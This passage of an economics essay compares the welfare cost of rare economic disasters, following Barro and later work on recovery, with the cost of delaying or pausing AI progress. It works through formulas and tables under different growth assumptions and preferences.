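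### How the result changes with γ and θ

The table gives the 2007 results as percentages of output. The stock premium is the extra yearly return on unlevered stocks, in percentage points. In each case Barro adjusts ρ to hold the effective rate of time preference, the discount rate in the model's formulas for returns, at 2.7 percent. Returns still change with γ. For example, the safe interest rate is 1 percent at γ = 4 and 4.8 percent at γ = 3.

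| γ | Stock premium | Ordinary fluctuations (θ = 0.5) | Disasters (θ = 0.5) | Disasters (θ = 1) | Disasters (θ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.9 | 1.65 | 24.0 | 22.6 | 17.3 |
| 3.5 | 3.9 | 1.30 | 16.1 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.12 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The cost of disasters depends heavily on γ but little on θ, because it comes from risk and not from the timing of consumption. Lowering γ from 4 to 3 halves the cost, because the worst collapses then get much less extra weight. But even with log utility, where γ = 1, disasters cost 4.6 percent of output, about 90 times Lucas's estimate for recessions.

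Barro gives little weight to the lower rows because they imply a much smaller gap between stock and bond returns than the one observed in markets. A higher probability of disaster could restore the gap. At γ = 3, the probability would have to be 4.1 percent a year, and removing disasters would then be worth 60 percent of output. So if disasters explain stock returns, the welfare cost is large even with a lower γ.

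Evidence from outside the stock market points to lower values of γ. Raj Chetty used studies of how working hours respond to wages to argue that γ should be below 2 in standard models. Barro replies that Epstein–Zin preferences separate risk aversion from the willingness to trade work for leisure, so data on working hours do not limit γ. This removes the contradiction but provides no independent evidence that γ is 4.

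The result also depends on the rate of impatience, ρ. Barro's ρ of 5.2 percent is high compared with the 1 to 3 percent implied by Lucas's interest rate figures. With ρ at 3 percent and everything else unchanged, the formula gives a value of 41 percent of output for removing disasters, and the model's safe interest rate would be about minus 1 percent.

The historical sample is another source of uncertainty. If the ten largest wartime collapses had not happened, with preferences and average growth unchanged, the cost of disasters would be about 7 percent of output instead of 24. Worse collapses may also have gone unrecorded, because a devastated country may not keep economic accounts.

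Barro and Tao Jin tried to allow for this by fitting a power-law curve to the sizes of past falls. The curve extends beyond the largest fall in the data and gives extreme losses more weight. A γ of about 3 is then enough to explain stock returns, compared with 3.5 when Barro and Ursúa use only the observed falls. But the calculation becomes fragile, because the welfare cost now depends on the chance of losses larger than any in the records. With the curve for GDP, the predicted premium on stocks becomes infinite once γ reaches 3.5, and the welfare cost becomes infinite at 4.5.

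### Do economies recover?

The most serious objection to the 24 percent figure is that many economies recover. West Germany and Japan, for example, did not stay at half their pre-war income. Treating the whole fall as permanent overstates the harm if a country later makes up some of its losses.

Barro defended his assumption with the variance ratio. For a 20-year period, this is the variance of growth over the 20 years divided by 20 times the variance of growth over one year. If shocks are permanent and independent, variance grows in proportion to the length of the period, so the ratio equals 1. If economies return to a fixed trend, the ratio falls towards zero over long periods.

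John Cochrane found a ratio of about one-third for the United States over 20 to 30 years, which suggests that most shocks fade. But in Barro's sample of 19 rich countries between 1870 and 2005, the median ratio was 1.00 over 20 years and 0.96 over 30. The United States had the lowest ratio. Unlike most of the other countries, it happened to return to roughly its old trend after the Depression and the Second World War.

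This is good evidence against a full return to trend, but it does not rule out partial recovery. Barro's median ratio is 1.31 over five years and drops back to 1.00 over twenty. That pattern could arise if losses build up for several years and countries then regain part of them. A century of data also contains only a handful of separate 20-year periods.

Barro later joined a team that measured recovery directly. In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010) studied consumption in 24 countries, using records that start between 1890 and 1914. Their statistical model allows a disaster to unfold over several years and consumption to grow unusually fast afterwards. On average, consumption fell by about 30 percent over about six years. About half of the fall was later reversed, leaving a lasting loss of about 15 percent.

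Halving the lasting loss from each collapse reduces the welfare cost of disasters by much more than half, because Barro's formula gives much more weight to the largest falls. If only half of each of the 60 measured falls had lasted, the other half had done no harm, and Barro's other parameters were unchanged, removing disasters would be worth about 3 percent of output. The true figure must be higher, since years of severe hardship do harm even if they end, and some countries recover much less than others.

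Recovery also raises the γ implied by stock returns. Shareholders face a smaller threat if output bounces back, so investors must dislike risk more to demand the same premium. Nakamura and colleagues need a γ of 6.4 to match the data, which gives a welfare cost of about 6 percent in the illustration. They do not report a welfare cost themselves, but conclude that it would be well above the cost in a model without disasters and well below Barro's.

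Their results also address George Constantinides's objection that Barro makes consumption look riskier than it is by treating a fall that took several years as a single sudden drop. In their model, where disasters unfold over several years, stock prices crash when a disaster begins but consumption reaches its lowest point years later, so shares lose value before people need money most. With the same preferences, a model with sudden and permanent disasters produces a stock premium ten times as large as theirs.

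How much an economy recovers may depend on what caused the collapse. Nakamura and colleagues cite work by Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena on 190 countries between 1960 and 2001, which found partial recovery after civil wars but none after financial crises. The ten largest falls in Barro's list all came around a war. If countries usually regain part of what they lose in wars, the correction for recovery applies to the collapses that account for most of his 24 percent.

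### What markets imply about catastrophes

Past collapses may be a poor guide to unprecedented dangers, such as nuclear terrorism. *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes* (Pindyck and Wang, 2009) therefore infers the risk from American economic and financial data for 1947 to 2008. In its model, sudden shocks destroy part of the capital stock, which includes skills and know-how as well as buildings and machines. The paper uses the pattern of stock returns to estimate how often investors expect such shocks and how large they expect them to be.

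In Pindyck and Wang's model, a shock occurs about every 16 months, but the average loss is only 4 percent. The probability of a loss of 15 percent or more is 1.7 percent a year. This matches Barro's figure, though partly by coincidence, because the two studies measure different things. Losses of at least that size average about 18 percent in Pindyck and Wang's model and 29 percent in Barro's data. Pindyck and Wang estimate that γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 3.1.

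Pindyck and Wang then asked how large a permanent tax on consumption people would accept if the money could limit the damage from any shock. The results below assume an intertemporal elasticity of 1.5.

| Largest loss still possible | Highest tax worth paying |
|---|---|
| None (no sudden shocks at all) | 52% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 15% | 7% |
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |

The 7 percent figure most closely matches Barro's question, since it concerns losses above his threshold. It is much lower than his 24 percent mainly because extreme losses are very rare in the model. Insurance against losses of 15 percent or more would also cost about 7 percent of consumption a year. Roughly half of that would cover the expected loss, and the rest is what people would pay to avoid the risk.

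The 52 percent figure is less convincing. It includes small, frequent shocks and is based on the assumption that consumption is as volatile as the stock market, although people's spending is far steadier than share prices. Pindyck and Wang use 13.5 percent for the standard deviation of ordinary fluctuations, compared with Barro's 2 percent for consumption, so they find that people would pay a tax of 44 percent to remove ordinary fluctuations alone, which Barro values at 1.6 percent. Like Barro, they also treat every loss as permanent, and they acknowledge that recoveries would lower their estimates.

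The tax rates are the most people would pay for protection, whether or not anyone can provide it. Barro leaves open whether central banks can make collapses rarer or smaller. He suggests that Europeans created the European Union and the euro more to prevent another war than for economic reasons, but he doubts that anyone yet knows whether such institutions reduce the risk.

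## What a delay does to the path of consumption

Suppose consumption starts at 100 and would grow at 10 percent a year with AI, but at 2 percent without it. If AI arrives on time, consumption is 110.5 after one year and 272 after ten. If AI arrives a year late, the figures are 102 and 251. From the end of the first year onwards, consumption is 7.7 percent lower than it would have been without the delay.

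A delay lowers average consumption, which Lucas's formula for the welfare cost of recessions, ½γσ², holds fixed. If everyone knew the length of the delay in advance, the formula would give a cost of zero, because consumption would not be uncertain.

### How much of AI's value a delay loses

The cost of a delay follows from the value of AI itself. Let h(s) be the amount by which AI has raised the logarithm of consumption s years after it arrives. With log utility, this is also the gain in utility at that date. The discounted average of these gains is

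H = ρ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) h(t) dt

If AI arrives D years late, each gain comes D years later and people discount it by a further e^(−ρD), so the average falls to e^(−ρD)H. If λ is the share by which consumption on the delayed path must rise at every date to make up for this, then

ln(1 + λ) = (1 − e^(−ρD))H

With ρ at 2 percent, the factor in brackets is 0.0198 for a one-year delay, so the delay loses about 2 percent of AI's value, measured in logs. The formula assumes that the whole sequence of gains moves back by D years and that nobody makes up the lost time.

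### Four cases

The following cases are illustrations that use assumed growth rates, log utility and a ρ of 2 percent. Each cost is a percentage of consumption at every date on the delayed path.

In the first case, AI raises growth from g = 2 percent to G = 10 percent, permanently and at once. Jones uses the same 10 percent in a thought experiment in Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of slides. The gain after t years is (G − g)t, which makes H equal to (G − g)/ρ, or 4, and gives

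ln(1 + λ) = (G − g)(1 − e^(−ρD))/ρ

The welfare cost of a one-year delay is 8.2 percent of consumption, and that of a five-year delay is 46 percent. Losing AI altogether would be far worse, since with an H of 4, AI raises welfare as much as multiplying consumption by 55 at every date.

If the faster growth would have started in T years without the delay, the right-hand side is multiplied by e^(−ρT). The welfare cost of a one-year delay falls slowly with T, from 6.7 percent for T = 10 to 5.5 percent for T = 20, because the loss is permanent once it starts.

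In the second case, AI doubles consumption once, and growth then returns to its old rate. H is ln 2, so

ln(1 + λ) = ln 2 × (1 − e^(−ρD))

The welfare cost of a one-year delay is 1.4 percent, and that of a five-year delay is 6.8 percent. During the delay, people consume half as much as they could have, but afterwards they consume as much as they would have without it.

The third case uses the first formula but assumes a much smaller effect, with AI adding half a percentage point to growth. A one-year delay then costs 0.5 percent.

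In the fourth case, a one-year delay opens the same gap of about 8 percent as in the first, but the gap then closes at 10 percent a year, so half of it has gone after seven years. If k is the rate of catch-up, the discounted average of the gap is

0.08 × ρ/(ρ + k)

With k at 10 percent, one-sixth of the permanent loss remains, and the cost is 1.3 percent. Including the year when the gap opens raises the cost to 1.4 percent.

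| Case | Cost of a one-year delay | Relative to Lucas's 0.05 percent | Delay that would cost 0.05 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rises from 2 to 10 percent | 8.2% | 165 times | 2 days |
| Consumption doubles once | 1.4% | 28 times | 13 days |
| Growth rises by half a point | 0.5% | 10 times | 5 weeks |
| An 8 percent gap closes at 10 percent a year | 1.3% | 27 times | 2 weeks |

In all four cases, the welfare loss from a year's delay is at least ten times Lucas's estimate of the loss from post-war recessions. A six-week delay like the one Anthropic adopted would cause a loss of 0.9 percent in the first case and 0.06 percent in the third, if it held back AI everywhere.

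### Small estimates of AI's effect on growth

The four costs differ by a factor of 16, so the result depends heavily on how AI would affect growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu has made the most sceptical well-known estimate. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), he puts the total gain in productivity over ten years at no more than 0.66 percent, and below 0.53 percent once he allows for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. If consumption rose by the same 0.66 percent, spread evenly over the decade, a one-year delay would cost only 0.01 percent, which is less than Lucas's figure for recessions.

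Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and estimated that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points. The welfare cost of the delay would be 0.13 percent if the extra growth lasted ten years and 0.7 percent if it lasted forever.

*From AI boom to economic bust*, a 2026 Korea Times column by an Oxford academic, rejects Dario Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent growth on similar grounds. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would produce only a one-time 20 percent increase in total output. By the second formula, the welfare loss from delaying a gain of that size by a year is 0.4 percent.

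### Weak links

The column adds up gains sector by sector, and Jones and Tonetti (2026) explain in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* why the total may be even smaller. In their model, production needs many different tasks, and doing more of one can't replace another. A hospital with unlimited free software still needs nurses. Tasks that improve slowly are weak links that hold back output, however good machines become at everything else.

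How far they do so depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy. If ε is below 1, output rises only by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε))

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. If the elasticity of substitution, ε, is 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. With their preferred ε of 0.3, infinite productivity in this work would raise GDP by 19 percent. With an ε of 0.75, GDP would rise to 3.4 times its old level. The result therefore depends heavily on ε, which economists can measure only roughly.

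These are one-off gains like the doubling in the second case. Growth can stay high only if machines keep taking over the remaining tasks. If they took over every task, growth would explode. If they never took over the last 5 percent, output would rise by a factor of 3.6 at ε = 0.3, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

Jones and Tonetti simulate how fast this might happen. In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. Half a percentage point of extra growth from 2020 would have put it 22 percent above trend by then, so the third case assumes somewhat larger gains from AI over the next few decades than this simulation does. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the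 computer industry, and growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040.

Neither simulation is a firm forecast. The fast one starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate. Both rest on a history of automation that Jones and Tonetti obtained by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. If automation was actually half as fast, their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

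*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses the same argument to predict large gains that come late. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet growth stayed near 2 percent. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, concludes that growth will change only modestly for ten or twenty years. Jones's slides allow that AI may only keep growth at 2 percent as older sources of progress fade. Even then, if growth would otherwise have slipped to 1.5 percent, postponing AI would cause the same loss as in the third case.

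### Explosive growth

Other economists expect the bottlenecks to ease sooner. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies two feedback loops that reinforce each other. Better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors sends output to infinity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

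If output really became infinite, any delay would have an infinite cost under log utility, because people would go without infinite consumption during the delay. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, rule out infinite output as physically impossible. They expect that an economy without human labour could grow about as fast as its stock of computing power, or 20 to 30 percent a year by their estimate. If growth rose from 2 percent to that range at once, a year's delay would cost between 20 and 32 percent of consumption.

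In nearly every growth model that Trammell and Korinek review, fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, dramatically raises growth. Automating research speeds up this change but may not be enough to cause it. An AI that can do all of a scientist's thinking but can't build a factory might therefore produce a result closer to the second case than the first.

The two camps disagree mainly about how soon machines can do the last tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the dispute to these weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, found much of a talk by Jones sensible but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones does.

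The table converts these estimates into the cost of a one-year delay. It assumes that every gain in productivity or output produces an equal gain in consumption, and that gains start immediately unless the table gives a date.

| Effect of AI | Cost of a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu: 0.66 percent over ten years | 0.01% |
| Jones and Tonetti: unlimited software | 0.04% |
| Aghion and Bunel: 0.7 points a year for ten years | 0.13% |
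| Jones and Tonetti: unlimited cognitive work | 0.3% |
| Jones and Tonetti: all but 5 percent of tasks automated | 2.6% |
| Growth jumps from 2 to 10 percent in 2040 | 6.2% |
| Growiec and Prettner: growth of 20 to 30 percent | 20–32% |

The evidence favours costs below 1 percent for the next ten years. Growth is still within its historical range, and the models that produce explosive growth do so only if automation spreads through physical work as well as software. The third case seems the best single guide to that period, though its estimate could easily be too high or too low.

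When the effect of AI is uncertain, the right figure under log utility is the probability-weighted average of ln(1 + λ) across all the cases, not the value for the most likely one. The extreme cases raise this average. With a 10 percent chance of the first case and a 90 percent chance of the third, the welfare cost of a year's delay is 1.2 percent, nearly two-thirds of it from the first case. Even Acemoglu's estimate, combined with a 1 percent chance of the first case, gives 0.09 percent, which is more than Lucas's figure.

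### Does the economy catch up?

In the first case, most of the loss comes after the delay ends, so its size depends heavily on the speed of catch-up. The table starts from a gap of 8 percent and varies the rate at which the gap closes.

| Share of the remaining gap closed each year | Time for half the gap to close | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 8.3% |
| 2% | 35 years | 4.1% |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.3% |
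| 10% | 7 years | 1.3% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.4 years | 0.3% |

If the gap closed as soon as the delay ended, the only loss would be the consumption missed during the year of delay, worth 0.08 percent. Even that is slightly more than Lucas's estimate.

To catch up, the economy must grow faster than the rate AI would have brought anyway. Closing a tenth of an 8 percent gap in a year requires growth of about 10.8 percent instead of 10. One reason to expect this faster growth is that computing power can keep growing during a pause. If companies stop training stronger models but continue to build data centres, the first model after the pause can use far more computing power than the last one before it. Researchers can also keep finding better methods with the models they have.

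How much a stock of unused chips speeds up progress after a pause depends on what was holding progress back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several possible bottlenecks, including human labour, data, and the computing power that companies need for experiments and training. The stock helps if chips were scarce, but much less if the scarce input was researchers' judgement or the results of experiments that nobody ran during the pause.

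The chips needed for the catch-up may also not be available. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports estimates that AI spending accounts for about half of American economic growth, and warns that a slowdown could unsettle the investors who fund it. A fall in investment would weaken the catch-up and could also cause an ordinary recession. The recession matters less by this measure. If growth is 2 percent, losing half of it lowers consumption by about 1 percent, and a loss of that size for a single year is as bad as losing 0.02 percent forever.

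If each generation of AI helps to build the next, delaying one by a year also delays all later ones by a year. Countries that rebuild after a war already know how to make what they lost, but an economy after a pause must still discover what it missed. This is a reason not to apply the recovery rates from Barro's disasters to a pause in AI.

The slow spread of AI through ordinary businesses, by contrast, lowers the cost of a delay. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion piece, contrasts OpenAI's hundreds of new mathematics papers with a bank whose chatbot still can't sort out a transfer of funds. Levanon, in *Economic Outlook*, similarly argues that actual GDP lags behind what AI already makes possible, and that the economy will spend the next several years closing the gap. If so, businesses could still gain a lot from existing models during a year without better ones, and consumption might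 hardly fall below its path at first. If existing models lifted growth to 5 percent during the pause, and growth then rose to 10 percent, the one-year cost in the first case would drop from 8.2 to 5.1 percent, even without any later catch-up.

The loss seems most likely to be partly temporary and partly permanent. If half of an 8 percent gap closes at 10 percent a year and the other half never closes, the cost is 4.8 percent, and the permanent half accounts for 4 points of that. Anyone who argues that a pause does little harm because progress will catch up therefore needs to show that nearly all of the lost ground is recovered. Nobody has measured how much AI progress would recover after such a pause, because none has happened.

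### Is a little progress worth a trillion dollars?

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026), the economist Matt Clancy supposes that growth in American income per person rises from 2 percent to 2.1 percent for one year, then returns to 2 percent. Income per person is about $90,000, so the average American is $90 a year richer. Over 25 more years of work and across 340 million people, that comes to $765 billion.

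Clancy also assumes that progress in medicine speeds up by the same 5 percent, which adds 1.8 days to each life. At $282,000 for a year of life, the low end of the US health department's range, this is worth another $479 billion. The total is about $1.2 trillion.

His essay is about funding research and doesn't discuss pauses. The AI policy researcher Séb Krier connected it to pauses in June, in a comment that Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier* (2026) reproduced. When people talk about pausing AI, Krier thinks of the lost value, the poverty that would persist and the deaths from delayed medicine. He accepts that some version of a pause may be worth considering, but wants strong evidence first.

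Clancy's arithmetic is right, but the trillion dollars is a small gain spread over a very large economy. Excluding health benefits, it amounts to 0.1 percent of income in every later year, or twice Lucas's estimate for recessions. By the same method, Lucas's 0.05 percent would come to about $380 billion, although economists usually cite it as evidence that recessions hardly matter. A dollar total is useful for deciding whether a research programme is worth its budget, but less useful for judging a pause, because the harm a pause might prevent would also fall on 340 million people and would look just as enormous in dollars.

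The rough calculation leaves out discounting, as Clancy says. *What is progress worth?* describes his fuller model, which calculates how much money a government would need today, earning a market interest rate, to pay people enough each year to make up for the missing progress. This also comes to $1.2 trillion, so the lack of discounting is not the rough calculation's weak point.

The more important assumption for pauses is that the economy never loses the gains from extra growth. Clancy compares the economy to a runner who sprints briefly and stays ahead after slowing down. By the same logic, a runner who stops briefly stays behind. If the economy instead closed a tenth of the remaining gap each year, the $765 billion would shrink to about $280 billion.

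Krier's argument also depends on how much growth a pause would prevent. On Acemoglu's figures, AI raises annual growth by at most 0.066 percentage points. If a pause erased one year of that growth for good, Americans would lose about $500 billion in income over 25 years. If it only postponed a ten-year programme of improvements, incomes would be lower for about ten years, and the loss would be $200 billion. In the first of the four cases, the pause removes 8 percentage points of growth. If that growth were lost for good, the loss over 25 years would be $61 trillion, or about two years of American GDP.

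*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes a stronger version of the argument, comparing a pause in AI to a pause in electricity in 1880. It argues that AI will come to drive most technological progress, so stopping AI would eventually be like stopping technology itself. But at today's growth rate, a year with no growth at all would lower consumption by 2 percent if the loss were never made up. A year's pause in AI could reduce consumption by more than that only if AI would have pushed growth well above its present rate.

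## How diminishing marginal utility changes the cost of a delay

Marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, falls as people grow richer. If AI is about to make people very rich, much of the consumption they lose through a delay would have added little to their welfare. Whether this makes the total loss small depends on how one measures it.

Suppose that growth could rise from 2 to 10 percent now but instead rises a year later, and that ρ is 2 percent. The all-dates cost is the last section's measure, a percentage of consumption at every date on the delayed path. The delay-period cost is the share of consumption that people in an economy growing at 2 percent would have to lose for one year, with full recovery afterwards, for the loss to be as bad as the delay.

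| γ | All-dates cost | Delay-period cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 98% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 40% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 24% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 17% |

Raising γ from 1 to 4 lowers the all-dates cost by only an eighth but the delay-period cost by more than four-fifths. These figures are illustrative, as are the other worked examples on delay below.

### Why the two measures diverge

At every date after the delay ends, consumption would have been 8.3 percent higher if AI had arrived on time. Because that percentage is constant, its average over those years is the same however they are weighted. A higher γ only gives more weight to the first year, when the gap is still growing, so the all-dates cost can't fall far below 8.3 percent.

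A higher γ changes the value of 1 percent of consumption at every date. If consumption grows at 10 percent a year, the weight on a percentage change in consumption shrinks by 2 percent a year when γ is 1 and by 32 percent a year when γ is 4. Half of the total weight falls in the first 35 years when γ is 1, and in the first 2.2 years when γ is 4. With the higher γ, losing 7 percent of consumption forever is therefore hardly worse than losing it for a few years.

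This affects the comparison with recessions. Lucas measured their cost on a path growing at about 2 percent, while the all-dates cost is a share of a path that soon grows at 10 percent. To compare them on the same path, we can express the delay as the permanent loss of consumption that would be equally bad in an economy that keeps growing at 2 percent. That loss is 7.6 percent at γ = 1 and 1.9 percent at γ = 4. Lucas's figure rises from 0.05 to 0.2 percent over the same range of γ, so the delay goes from about 150 times as costly as recessions to about 9 times.

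### Deriving the delay-period cost

When γ is above 1, power utility is always negative and rises towards zero as consumption grows. It is easier to work with the shortfall, the distance below zero, which is proportional to c^(−(γ−1)). Set consumption today to 1. If consumption grows at rate g, the shortfall shrinks by (γ − 1)g a year, and discounting takes off another ρ, so the discounted shortfall declines at the rate

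κ = ρ + (γ − 1)g

With AI, it declines at the faster rate

K = ρ + (γ − 1)G

If AI arrives on time, the shortfalls over the whole future add up to 1/K. If it arrives D years late, they add up to

(1 − e^(−κD))/κ + e^(−κD)/K

The delay therefore adds

(1 − e^(−κD)) × (1/κ − 1/K)

Now suppose that people in an economy growing at rate g lose a share x of their consumption for D years. Their shortfall in those years is multiplied by (1 − x)^(−(γ−1)), which adds

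[(1 − x)^(−(γ−1)) − 1] × (1 − e^(−κD))/κ

Setting the two additions equal, cancelling the common factor and multiplying by κ leaves (1 − x)^(−(γ−1)) = 2 − κ/K, or

x = 1 − (2 − κ/K)^(−1/(γ−1))

At γ = 4, κ is 8 percent and K is 32 percent, so the bracket is 1.75 and x is 17 percent. In the log case, the same steps give −ln(1 − x) = (G − g)/ρ = 4, so x is 98 percent.

The equivalent percentage loss does not depend on the length of the delay, D. A delay of three years or six weeks is as bad as losing 17 percent of consumption for that long. A 17 percent fall meets Barro's threshold for a disaster, though Barro assumes that the lost output never returns.

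The formula assumes that, without the delay, faster growth would begin immediately. If it would instead begin T years from now, people would by then be richer even without AI, so the term 1 − κ/K must be multiplied by e^(−κT). At γ = 4, delaying a boom that is ten years away is as bad as losing 9 percent of today's consumption for the length of the delay. For a boom twenty years away, the equivalent loss is 5 percent, compared with 93 percent under log utility.

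### A ceiling on the loss

Faster growth with AI raises K, which brings κ/K closer to zero. The bracket cannot exceed 2, however fast the growth. The table shows the delay-period cost for different growth rates with AI, with g and ρ still at 2 percent.

| γ | Growth rises to 2.5% | to 10% | to 30% | without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 98% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 47% | 50% |
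| 3 | 6.5% | 24% | 28% | 29% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 17% | 19% | 21% |

The limit exists because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. The most AI could do through consumption is lift people to that ceiling immediately, so a delay deprives them of at most the gap between their current utility and the ceiling for as long as it lasts. At γ = 2, halving a person's consumption doubles that gap, so losing half of her consumption for a year is as bad as waiting a year for unlimited wealth. At γ = 4, the gap is inversely proportional to the cube of consumption, so a 21 percent loss of consumption is enough to double it.

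With a high γ, the cost also depends less on the growth forecast. Under log utility, the all-dates cost rises from 0.5 to 32 percent when the forecast changes from half a point of extra growth to growth of 30 percent. At γ = 4, the delay-period cost rises only from 5 to 19 percent over the same range.

Jones (2023) explores the same ceiling in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He sets the utility of being dead at zero and adds a constant to power utility so that being alive is worth more. The constant appears on both the delayed and the undelayed path, so it doesn't affect the results above, but it does show how close to the ceiling people may already be. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. This implies that the average American already has about 86 percent of the highest utility that consumption could provide at γ = 2, and about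 95 percent at γ = 4.

Jones calculates the largest one-off risk of human extinction worth accepting for an AI boom that has no effect on ordinary mortality. At γ = 2, this risk is 4.9 percent if the boom brings growth of 10 percent and 7.1 percent if it brings infinite consumption. With utility very close to logarithmic, those figures rise to 35 and 93 percent. Under exact log utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, which is one reason to doubt log utility at very high levels of consumption.

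### Why booms count for less than collapses

Barro leaves large, sudden gains, which he calls rare bonanzas, out of his model. He argues that people who strongly dislike risk care far less about them than about disasters, and the ceiling also explains why. The table compares a 10 percent chance that consumption rises tenfold with a 10 percent chance that it falls by nine-tenths. Each figure is the certain change in consumption that would be as good or as bad as the gamble.

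| γ | 10 percent chance of ten times as much | 10 percent chance of one-tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% gain | 21% loss |
| 2 | 9.9% gain | 47% loss |
| 3 | 5.4% gain | 70% loss |
| 4 | 3.6% gain | 79% loss |

Under log utility, the chance of a boom is worth slightly more than the chance of an equally large collapse costs. At γ = 4, the chance of a collapse matters about twenty times as much as the chance of a boom, which is worth 3.6 percent. A larger boom would not help, since a 10 percent chance of unlimited consumption is also worth 3.6 percent.

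Barro's other reason for leaving bonanzas out is historical. Among 19 rich countries between 1880 and 2005, yearly growth was skewed towards large falls in 14, and only France, the Netherlands and Switzerland showed a substantial skew towards large gains. That record is little guide to AI, because a jump to 10 percent growth would have no precedent in it, but the argument about diminishing marginal utility applies to AI as much as to anything else.

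Under power utility, a γ of 4 makes collapse terrible and a boom nearly worthless, so delaying AI for safety would give up little. Barro uses this γ but rejects power utility, so taking his disasters seriously doesn't by itself imply that a delay would give up little.

### Barro's preferences make delay expensive

Delaying a boom that is certain to come involves no risk, so the rows of the delay-period tables are really values of θ, which Barro sets at 0.5.

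With θ at 0.5, the value of a year's consumption is proportional to its square root, so quadrupling consumption always doubles its value, and there is no ceiling. Barro's formula for the price-dividend ratio V is 1/V = ρ − (1 − θ)s, where s is the growth rate of the equally good safe economy. With his ρ of 5.2 percent, 1/V reaches zero when s is 10.4 percent. Disasters and ordinary fluctuations put s about 1.3 percentage points below average growth, so this happens when growth averages about 11.7 percent. If growth stayed above that rate forever, V would be infinite, and no finite amount of output today could make up for losing the future.

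Barro designed his model for economies that grow at 2 percent, and he states the condition that keeps V finite. An infinite value is a sign that the formula no longer applies, since no economy can grow at 12 percent forever. But the costs are already very high when V is still finite.

If growth rises to 10 percent and the risks stay the same, the all-dates cost of a one-year delay is 8.3 percent, close to its value in every other case. The delay-period cost is undefined, because even losing all consumption for the year would be less bad than the delay. An economy growing at 2 percent would have to lose all its consumption for about five years to match the harm from the delay, or for 41 years if neither economy faced any risk.

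Nobody could survive a year without consumption, so these durations only show how heavily the formula weights the distant future. They are less extreme if the boom is limited. If growth stayed at 10 percent for 30 years and then returned to 2 percent, a one-year delay would be as bad as losing all consumption for slightly more than a year. Under power utility with γ = 4, the same 30-year boom gives a loss of 17 percent, as before.

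A person with Barro's preferences therefore has strong reasons both to avoid collapse and to want the boom soon. Whether a delay loses little welfare depends on θ, and the evidence about θ is weaker than the evidence about γ. Barro acknowledges that average returns on stocks and bonds can't separate θ from ρ. The size of the stock premium, which supports his γ, does not depend on θ. In his model, the fall in share prices when risk rises shows only that θ is below 1.

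Barro rejects the higher estimates of θ from studies like Robert Hall's, which compare consumption growth with interest rates over time. He objects that interest rates often move because uncertainty has changed, which hides how consumption growth responds to interest rates. But his own value of 0.5 comes from a single study, by Gruber.

Lucas's figures for returns and growth give a middle position, with θ at most 2.5. When θ is 2.5, ρ is zero and the delay-period cost of a jump to 10 percent growth is 32 percent. When θ is 2 and ρ is 1 percent, the cost is 42 percent. The 17 percent figure requires a θ of 4, which would be hard to reconcile with how much people save, at least if goods stay the same as people grow richer.

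### Do new goods keep marginal utility high?

The goods people consume have changed over time. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that extra horses add less and less to welfare and conclude that welfare has a ceiling. Yet a middle-class American today probably lives better than anyone could with unlimited horses and nothing else, because inventions have raised the ceiling that applied to horses alone.

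Economists usually account for new goods by correcting the inflation figures. William Nordhaus proposed asking how much extra income a person would need to be as well off without the new product. Trammell replies that there may be no such amount. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of Nathan Rothschild, who had enormous wealth but died of an infection in 1836, when no amount of money could have bought him an antibiotic.

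In Trammell's model, utility is the sum of the utilities from many different goods, each with its own ceiling. Marginal utility then depends on consumption per product. If total consumption and the range of products both double, people consume as much of each product as before, and an extra dollar is worth as much as before. If n is the growth rate of the range of products, the formula for the interest rate becomes

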